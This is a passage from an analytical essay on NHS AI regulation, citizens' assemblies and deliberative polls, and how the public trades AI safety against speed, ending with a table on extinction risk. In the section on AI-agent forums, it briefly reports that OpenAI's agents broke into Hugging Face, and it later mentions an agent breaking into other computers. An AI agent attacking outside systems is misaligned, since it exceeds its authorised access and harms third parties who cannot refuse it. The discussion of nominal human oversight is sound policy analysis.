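Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up while AI is entering the NHS?* reports that the regulator could also withdraw approval from products that stop working well and penalise their developers. The commission recommends plans that let the MHRA authorise certain updates in advance, so that developers needn't apply again for each one (Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) gives more detail). This would save time, but only a carefully written plan would prevent a developer from presenting a major change as a small one, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

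Staged authorisation resembles the adaptive speed limits that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, since the regulator first caps the scale of use and raises the cap as good evidence arrives. An example with invented numbers shows how large the first stage may need to be. Suppose doctors miss 8 of every 100 cancers on one kind of scan, and a new tool misses 12, though nobody knows this yet. Hospitals would have to test the tool on about 320 patients with cancer to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that it is worse, with a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging an equally good tool to be worse.

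If one scan in a hundred shows a cancer, that means about 32,000 scans. A hospital that reads 1,000 scans a month would need almost three years, while ten such hospitals together would need a little over three months. A very small first stage can therefore long delay a good tool without protecting patients much from a bad one.

How the tool is supervised determines who bears the burden of gathering this information. If the hospitals relied on the tool alone, it would miss about 13 more cancers during the trial than doctors would. If a doctor read every scan before seeing the tool's answer, and a cancer went unnoticed only when both missed it, patients would be no worse off than under ordinary care, apart from some false alarms. But the tool wouldn't yet save the doctors any time, so much of the promised speed would come only after the first stage.

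### Whether participants asked for faster adoption

Much of the plan matches what participants wanted. They asked for monitoring after release, rules that vary with risk, human oversight and regulators who can intervene. The commission's recommendations cover all of these, including monitoring throughout a product's life. The MHRA says in its announcement that several recommendations respond directly to the Health Foundation's research.

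The goal of faster adoption has other origins. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) says its mission includes supporting a government goal of making the NHS "the most AI-enabled healthcare system in the world" and supporting rules that attract investment. Participants recognised that AI could help patients, but Ipsos doesn't list leading the world in using it among their priorities. Nor did they give speed the rank it has in the commission's motto, "safe, fast and trusted".

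The plan also fits what industry wants. *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, by the technology trade association techUK, welcomes staged authorisation because it lets promising technologies reach patients while evidence builds. techUK had also asked for a fast track for low-risk tools, which participants would probably have accepted if someone still oversaw the tools. Participants and industry may disagree about riskier tools, because participants wanted accuracy and oversight assured before speed was considered.

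Staged authorisation follows that order if developers must provide good evidence of a tool's accuracy before any patient encounters it, and if supervisors prevent its remaining mistakes from doing harm. It would reverse the order if the MHRA accepted weak early evidence and relied on patients to reveal the problems. Both versions would carry the same "L-plate", but they would differ in how accurate a tool must be before the first stage and in whether supervisors have enough time to disagree with its output.

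That second condition is hard to meet. ai@cam warns that a "human in the loop" can become a superficial form of control, where someone is nominally responsible for a decision the AI system has in practice already made. Suppose a tool makes 100 mistakes, and a doctor who carefully checked every answer would catch half of them. If she has time to check only one answer in five and accepts the rest, she will catch about 10. A hospital could then report that a human oversaw every decision, although 90 mistakes got through. Real oversight uses some of the time AI was supposed to save, so participants who made it a condition were accepting smaller time savings, whether or not they thought of it this way.

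Consent is another difficulty. Patients in the first stage take extra risk partly for the benefit of later patients, much as volunteers in a vaccine trial do. But trial volunteers agree to this, while patients may be included only because they live near a hospital that has joined the scheme. The commission recommends that patients be told when AI is involved in their care. National Voices' participants wanted more, including a chance to speak to a person and to opt out where needed. Letting patients refuse would slow evidence collection somewhat but make the first stage much easier to justify.

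The gap may be larger for low-risk tools. About 40 percent of UK GPs reportedly use AI scribes. According to HTN, the MHRA has confirmed that some products intended only for tasks like transcribing and summarising consultations are not medical devices under the current rules, though other laws, such as those on data protection, still apply. But participants accepted lighter requirements on condition that robust oversight remained for all uses, so moving more tools outside medical device regulation would meet that condition only if someone else oversaw them.

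Another public dialogue, in March 2026, dealt specifically with AI scribes. Digital Health's *NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds* describes how participants wanted national bodies to check data security, staff training and the accuracy of the notes. The healthcare AI firm Newton's Tree, which monitors AI systems for the NHS, commissioned the dialogue and could profit from more oversight. But HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, shares the concern and has opened its own investigation into these tools in hospitals. Its *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) describes the technology as accelerating before anyone fully understands its effects on patient safety.

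The commission found that developers register many AI products in the lowest risk class on their own declaration, and it thinks some of these products may need more oversight before anyone uses them. Following its advice would slow the deployment of those products.

### The government's response

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, in MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). *Government accepts all 44 recommendations from regulation of AI in healthcare report* (Bone, 2026) quotes the government's commitment to an approach that "supports innovation while maintaining patient safety". Read literally, this means moving as fast as safety allows, which is close to what participants wanted, but the wording does not specify how much safety is required.

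Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the MHRA's ten priorities for the next year, including stronger checks after release and "safe iteration and earlier patient access". The law hasn't changed yet. The government has promised legislation and guidance, and the MHRA has opened a third round of AI Airlock, a programme for testing medical AI under the regulator's supervision. The round's themes come from the commission's recommendations (Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare*, 2026).

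A health bill would also let ministers create a licensing system for medical devices, including AI. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) notes that the details will come in later regulations. Those regulations could determine whether "earlier patient access" means earlier testing or a lower standard of proof.

One provision of the same bill could speed up access without reducing safety. It would let the MHRA share information with foreign regulators without negotiating a separate agreement each time, which official estimates suggest could bring some products to market three to six months sooner. If a British regulator can use test results that a foreign one already has, patients get the same evidence with less delay, so participants who put accuracy first would have no reason to object.

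### A threshold that varies with risk

Of the three ways to value safety, a threshold best fits the workshops, where participants wanted a higher threshold for riskier tools. In the earlier example of a developer looking for faults, a regulator might require the developer to find 80 of the 100 faults in software that drafts appointment letters, and 94 in a diagnostic tool. The letter software could then go into use as soon as training ended, while the diagnostic tool would have to wait three weeks.

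Participants wanted a tool to be at least as good as a clinician. Clinicians make mistakes, so a tool can meet this standard without being perfect, and testing can then stop. Someone who ranked safety lexically above speed, accepting no loss of safety for any gain in speed, might never release a tool. The participants' standard fits the idea that speed can be "unlocked", which would hardly ever happen under a lexical ranking.

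Their acceptance of lighter rules for low-risk tools is weaker evidence. Even someone who cared only about safety could accept such rules, because a regulator with few staff might relax its checks on letter-writing software to spend more time on diagnostic tools, which could make patients safer overall.

It is harder to tell whether participants had a firm safety threshold or weighed safety heavily against speed. A case where speed has unusually large benefits would distinguish the two. Suppose an AI tool finds 88 of 100 tumours, a clinician finds 92, and patients in one region wait six months to see any clinician. Someone with a firm threshold would keep the tool out even there, while someone weighing safety against delay might allow it, at least until more clinicians arrive. The findings Ipsos lists don't include an answer to a case like this, and the carers National Voices consulted disagreed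 about how much speed they would give up for reassurance.

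## Other public deliberations on AI and what such evidence can establish

Other groups have deliberated about AI agents, policing, electricity supply and national policy. Several of them, like the participants in the medical workshops, wanted more caution for riskier uses. But the organisers asked their questions in similar ways, which makes the agreement weaker evidence.

### A poll on Colorado's AI law

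A deliberative poll measures people's opinions before and after they discuss a subject. According to Colorado Politics (2026), James Fishkin, who now directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, began developing the method in the late 1980s and held the first one in Britain in 1994. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the usual steps. The organisers poll a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing material, let them talk in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. Average opinions often change substantially, and participants end up knowing more.

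In October 2025, Fishkin's lab, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, held a public deliberation about a Colorado law on AI. The law covered programs that help make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, rather than chatbots. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part, and that the lab compared them with control groups of 273 and 67. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, consumer rights, and the legal responsibilities of companies that build or use AI.

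Colorado passed its AI law in 2024 to prevent discrimination (KUNC, *AI policy group makes recommendations*, 2026). After criticism from industry, legislators postponed the law and then replaced it with a narrower one (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026). The new bill lets people ask for a human to review a decision that goes against them, according to the Colorado General Assembly.

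This dispute set consumer protection against innovation but had little to do with speed. A duty to explain decisions makes software more expensive to use without necessarily delaying it. Support for the law would show that people want companies to pay for consumer protection, but not how long people would wait for a safer product.

The lab's summary describes the poll's design, but the changes in opinion are in a separate report. The design includes control groups, which help separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of outside events. Suppose support for a rule rises from 60 to 70 percent among participants, and from 60 to 66 percent among people who didn't deliberate, perhaps because an AI accident was in the news. Deliberation then accounts for about 4 of the 10 points.

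Groups of this size can reveal only fairly large effects. If opinion is evenly divided, the national participants would have to differ from their control group by about 9 percentage points, and the Colorado participants by about 18, before chance became an unlikely explanation. Participants also influence one another. If the 202 people talked in groups of ten, and the correlation between members' answers was 0.1, their answers would provide only as much information as about 106 independent ones.

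### Riskier uses with safeguards

In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to these riskier uses if safeguards protected their privacy or kept the user in control, for example by requiring approval before the agent completed an action.

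That is hard to reconcile with the view that no benefit can justify any loss of safety, because a user who has to approve an agent's actions will sometimes approve a mistake. But it is consistent with either setting a firm safety threshold or weighing risks against benefits, since the announcement doesn't specify how good the safeguards had to be.

Approval also protects the user more than anybody else. A user can stop an agent from paying the wrong bill, but a company has no chance to refuse when an agent attacks its computers. Participants gave their views eight months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and might now ask for safeguards that protect outsiders.

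The lab had earlier worked with Meta on a larger forum about chatbots. *Navigating the Future of AI*, from Stanford CDDRL, the research centre that houses the lab, reports that 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered how chatbots should interact with humans. Their views could help a company design a chatbot, but are of little help in deciding when to release one.

### A Swiss assembly that wanted faster politics

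The citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland had far fewer members but gave them much more freedom. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), from the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, describes how 40 people met for four days in November 2025, heard from experts and politicians, chose five issues, and wrote 20 proposals.

The members thought AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics", so they urged politicians to act without delay. They asked for a federal AI office, an independent body to audit compliance with ethical rules, and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also wanted reliable funding for AI research and development. None of the 20 proposals would pause AI or set a level of safety that a system must reach before release.

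They did ask for everyone to remain free not to use AI, and for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own. They called AI a "good servant, bad master". Yet the 39 members surveyed at the end reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before.

The organisers tried hard to assemble a representative group, but this is difficult. They wrote to 7,000 random addresses, 734 people answered a survey, and 177 of those, about 2.5 percent of the people invited, were willing to attend for four days. The volunteers were more educated and less often right-wing than the other respondents. Weighting the final draw corrected some of this, but it could not show what the people who ignored the letter think.

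### Dialogues in Cambridge, Liverpool and London

*AI and the Missions for Government* (Harris, Kinsella and Mendez-Sayer, 2024) describes two one-day workshops in September 2024, with 19 people in Cambridge and 21 in Liverpool. Participants talked with AI specialists about health, crime, education and energy, then discussed what would need to happen for AI to benefit the public.

They had high hopes that AI would speed things up, mostly in public services. They wanted it to shorten waits for court cases, reduce nurses' paperwork and bring new drugs to patients sooner. They knew the NHS was under great strain, but still thought it should plan its use of AI carefully instead of grabbing a quick fix "in desperation". Most also wanted AI to be a "co-pilot" for doctors, with a person responsible for each diagnosis.

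One Cambridge participant, whose specialists were reluctant to operate, felt differently and would say "sign me up tomorrow" if an AI system could predict with great confidence that surgery would help. Bostrom's point that sick people have more reason to accept risk applies here, and a report of the majority view can easily obscure it.

The groups were strictest about criminal justice, where they didn't want AI to make decisions at all. They argued for two conditions that more accurate software wouldn't satisfy: the public should first discuss what the police are for, and the police should regain people's trust before using AI in any significant way.

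The Royal Academy of Engineering held a less structured event in London in July 2025, where members of the public met entrepreneurs, academics and policymakers. Some participants worried that companies would introduce driverless cars too fast, without enough testing. They proposed "red buttons" to keep people in control, and regulators "with teeth". When a surgeon asked whether participants would let a machine operate on them without a human in control, most said "not yet", which suggests they might accept it once it met some threshold.

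### Four tests

How much these exercises show about safety and speed depends on whether participants considered the downsides of delay, whether they could reject the technology, who framed the choice, and whether the result would hold up in a comparison or if the exercise were repeated. The table applies these criteria to each exercise, including the British medical ones and a citizens' jury in Brussels.

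| Deliberation | Cost of delay | Freedom to reject AI | Who framed the choice | Control group or repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poll on Colorado's law | Not reported | Judged rules for AI, not whether to use it | University, using an existing law | Two control groups |
| Forum on AI agents | Not reported | Could oppose particular uses | University and six companies | Two countries; no control group mentioned |
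| Forum on chatbots | Not reported | Judged how chatbots should behave | University and Meta | Four countries |
| Swiss assembly | No direct comparison | Chose its own issues | University AI centre | None mentioned |
| Cambridge and Liverpool | Discussed slow public services | Rejected AI decisions in criminal justice | University, using government goals | Two cities, no control group mentioned |
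| London event | One question mentioned shorter waits | Could say "not yet" | Engineering academy | None mentioned |
| Brussels jury | Not reported | No | Researchers on the project | None mentioned |
| Health Foundation workshops | Traded speed against accuracy and equity | Mostly assumed hospitals would use AI | Ipsos, with the regulator's commission | A separate poll agreed |
| National Voices workshops | Discussed speed against scrutiny | Drew red lines around some decisions | Charities, for the regulator | None mentioned |

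The first test is the hardest to pass. Several groups knew that slow services harm people, but none is known to have received an estimate of how many people a particular delay would harm. The London event came close. A specialist in medical imaging asked whether people would accept a fully automated system that read scans and decided the next step, especially if it shortened waiting times. The group talked mainly about trust, and some wondered whether people hold AI to a higher standard than doctors. The discussion did not establish how much longer they would be willing to wait for a doctor instead.

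In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) describe a jury they organised, in which about 20 Brussels residents considered an imaginary AI system that would decide which households got electricity during a shortage. The residents ranked households and values, and set conditions for using the system. But part of the method, called "guidance ethics", is about how to introduce a technology well, and doesn't let participants ask whether to use it at all. Pop Stefanija and Heyman criticise their own jury on the grounds that a group that can only attach conditions will seem to give a technology conditional support. The jury's conditions are therefore no evidence that its members wanted the system.

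The Swiss assembly is better evidence of acceptance because its members chose their own issues and could have proposed a ban or a pause. The Cambridge and Liverpool groups show that people may reject a use even when the question assumes AI can benefit the public.

Organisers also influence the answer by choosing the subject. Harris and colleagues noticed this in their own workshops, where many participants began by worrying about job losses, but the focus on overworked public services moved the discussion away from that concern. Someone reading only the conclusions might think that participants hardly cared about jobs. The medical workshops had a similar limit, because the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare wanted evidence about regulation.

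Sponsors may also prefer some answers to others. The forum on agents involved Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, several of which build or sell AI agents. An approval button would probably cost them much less than a year's delay. Academics and civil society groups checked the briefing material for balance, which made bias less likely, but they couldn't add options that the organisers never considered. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* presents the lab's partnership with Meta as a way to bring in ordinary people's concerns, which competition and profit might otherwise push aside. This risk is a good reason to consult the public, and also a reason not to let companies choose the questions alone.

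Universities have interests too. The head of the EPFL team gave the Swiss assembly its introduction to AI, and one of the assembly's proposals asks for lasting research funding for institutions including EPFL. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they didn't feel steered. But participants can judge only what they hear and may not notice missing arguments.

Evidence on the stability of opinion is limited. The Swiss members came to view AI more favourably, which counts against the idea that informed people always become more afraid of it, but without a control group it is unclear how much of the change came from the deliberation. They also called for limits after four days of learning, so ignorance is unlikely to be the only reason people ask for safeguards.

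Groups in several countries have asked for human control and for more caution when the stakes are higher. Their agreement is only a weak form of replication, because if every organiser invites AI experts, describes useful applications and asks what safeguards people want, similar answers may partly reflect similar methods. A stronger test would be to give one group a briefing that starts with the harms of AI and another a briefing that starts with the harms of delay, and see whether they reach the same conclusion.

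### Whether a small group can set limits for everyone

Advocates of deliberation think it could supply the authority that AI companies lack. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) observes that Americans want urgent action on AI but don't trust the institutions that would have to take it, and argues that consulting the public could help rebuild that trust. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) goes further and proposes slowing the technology down through a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of governments and AI companies.

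A global assembly would address the objection that American voters can't consent on behalf of everyone else. But only about 40 of 1,000 people chosen at random from around the world would be American. The US government, which currently rejects much milder limits, would have to let a mostly foreign assembly set the pace for American companies.

The most common objection is that these groups are too small. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that such deliberations have usually had only tens or hundreds of participants. If 60 percent of the public supports a rule, a random group of 40 still has about a 7 percent chance of a majority against it and a 6 percent chance of a tie. With 202 people, the chance of a majority against falls well below 1 percent. Small assemblies are therefore much better for finding reasons than for measuring how many people accept them. If a carer points out that a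 booking system may fail people who can't describe their symptoms, the point is equally good however many other members thought of it.

A deeper objection is that deliberation doesn't establish consent. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that a deliberative poll measures what the public would think under better conditions, which may differ from what it actually thinks. Such a poll also restricts people to options that somebody else chose. Suppose most members of an assembly come to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, while 80 percent of everyone else rejects it. A government that followed the assembly would impose the risk on people who had refused it, on the grounds that they would have agreed if they had attended.

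The objection is weaker when an assembly is more cautious than the public, because a government can usually lift a limit later if people remain unconvinced. But some people who die during the delay might have been saved, so the objection still partly applies. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues explore in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* whether technology could extend deliberation to many more people. If it could, governments would have less need to guess what everyone else would think.

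Deliberation is also slow. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, concedes that they need a lot of time and money, though it says that over 1,000 such processes have taken place worldwide and that they tend to reduce polarisation and build trust. The Brussels jury lost many of its members over three eight-hour sessions. An assembly would probably take too long to decide what to do about an AI agent that is already breaking into other computers.

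Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, deals with this by dividing the work. Assemblies would say what a society values and how much risk it will bear, set the bounds of emergency action in advance, and later review whether institutions had acted legitimately. Experts would diagnose technical problems, and officials would respond to emergencies within the agreed bounds. This division seems right, because assembly members need no special knowledge of computers to judge how much risk a benefit is worth.

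Frazier's *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026) offers a more specific plan. A council of a hundred randomly selected Americans would train for three months and then choose three "constitutions", documents that specify how an AI model should behave. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to use one of the three. The council couldn't write its own constitution, so like the Brussels jury it would depend on options written by others. Members of the public could submit one with 100,000 signatures. Because constitutions only cover how a model behaves, the council couldn't decide whether a company should build a more powerful one.

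Assemblies usually only advise. After a three-month process, about 150 randomly selected people from across the European Union gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, with AI as one topic among many. According to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, the Commission said the proposals would inform its work. If elected politicians keep the final decision, a small or badly framed assembly can do less damage, but the politicians can also ignore advice they dislike.

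### From medical tools and chatbots to extreme risks

No deliberation with a representative sample appears to have asked people how much risk of an AI catastrophe they would accept. The closest study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), surveyed the audience before and after a book talk at Harvard University in March 2026. It asked how likely they thought such a catastrophe was and how high a priority preventing one should be. But people who choose to attend a talk on existential risk aren't representative of the public, and asking about priorities doesn't show what anyone would give up to prevent a catastrophe.

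Among the 734 people who answered the Swiss survey, 63 percent were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The 40 assembly members came from this group. Their opening message asked for limits on autonomous decisions, but none of their 20 proposals dealt specifically with loss of control. They may have cared more about jobs and education, or they may have concentrated on problems that Switzerland could solve, since the companies building the most advanced models are elsewhere.

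People's views on medical AI tools apply only partly to AI that could kill everyone. If they want more proof for a diagnostic tool than for one that writes letters, because its mistakes are worse, they would probably want at least as much for a system that could cause extinction. But their views on medical tools don't establish how much proof they would want, because participants could compare a medical tool with a clinician, and no professional's record shows what chance of extinction is acceptable. The potential benefits are also much larger, so someone who would wait a year for a better scanner might not wait a year for a cure for ageing.

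The safeguards transfer even less well. Participants asked for human oversight, monitoring after release and a way to stop a harmful system, which all depend on people noticing the harm in time and still being able to act. Nobody can draw on experience of human extinction in the way patients and carers could draw on experience of illness, long waits and bad decisions.

A deliberation about extreme risk would also be difficult because experts disagree so much about the danger that participants might end up choosing which expert to believe instead of deciding how much risk to accept. Organisers could avoid this by asking conditional questions. For example, they could ask whether participants would delay a finished AI system that would prevent a million deaths a year, if one more year of safety work would halve its chance of causing human extinction. They could then ask the same people about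 several levels of risk.

| Chance of extinction if released now | Expected lives saved by waiting a year | Someone who minimises expected deaths | Someone with a limit of one in a million | Someone who ranks safety above everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 million | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| 1 in 10,000 | 400,000 | Releases | Waits | Waits |
| 1 in 10 million | 400 | Releases | Releases | Waits |

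These figures count only the eight billion people now alive, so someone who also cares about future generations would wait even if the risk were much lower. The organisers would have to ask about future generations separately. But participants wouldn't need to know how dangerous AI is, and their answers would distinguish three attitudes that can all be described as "safety comes first".
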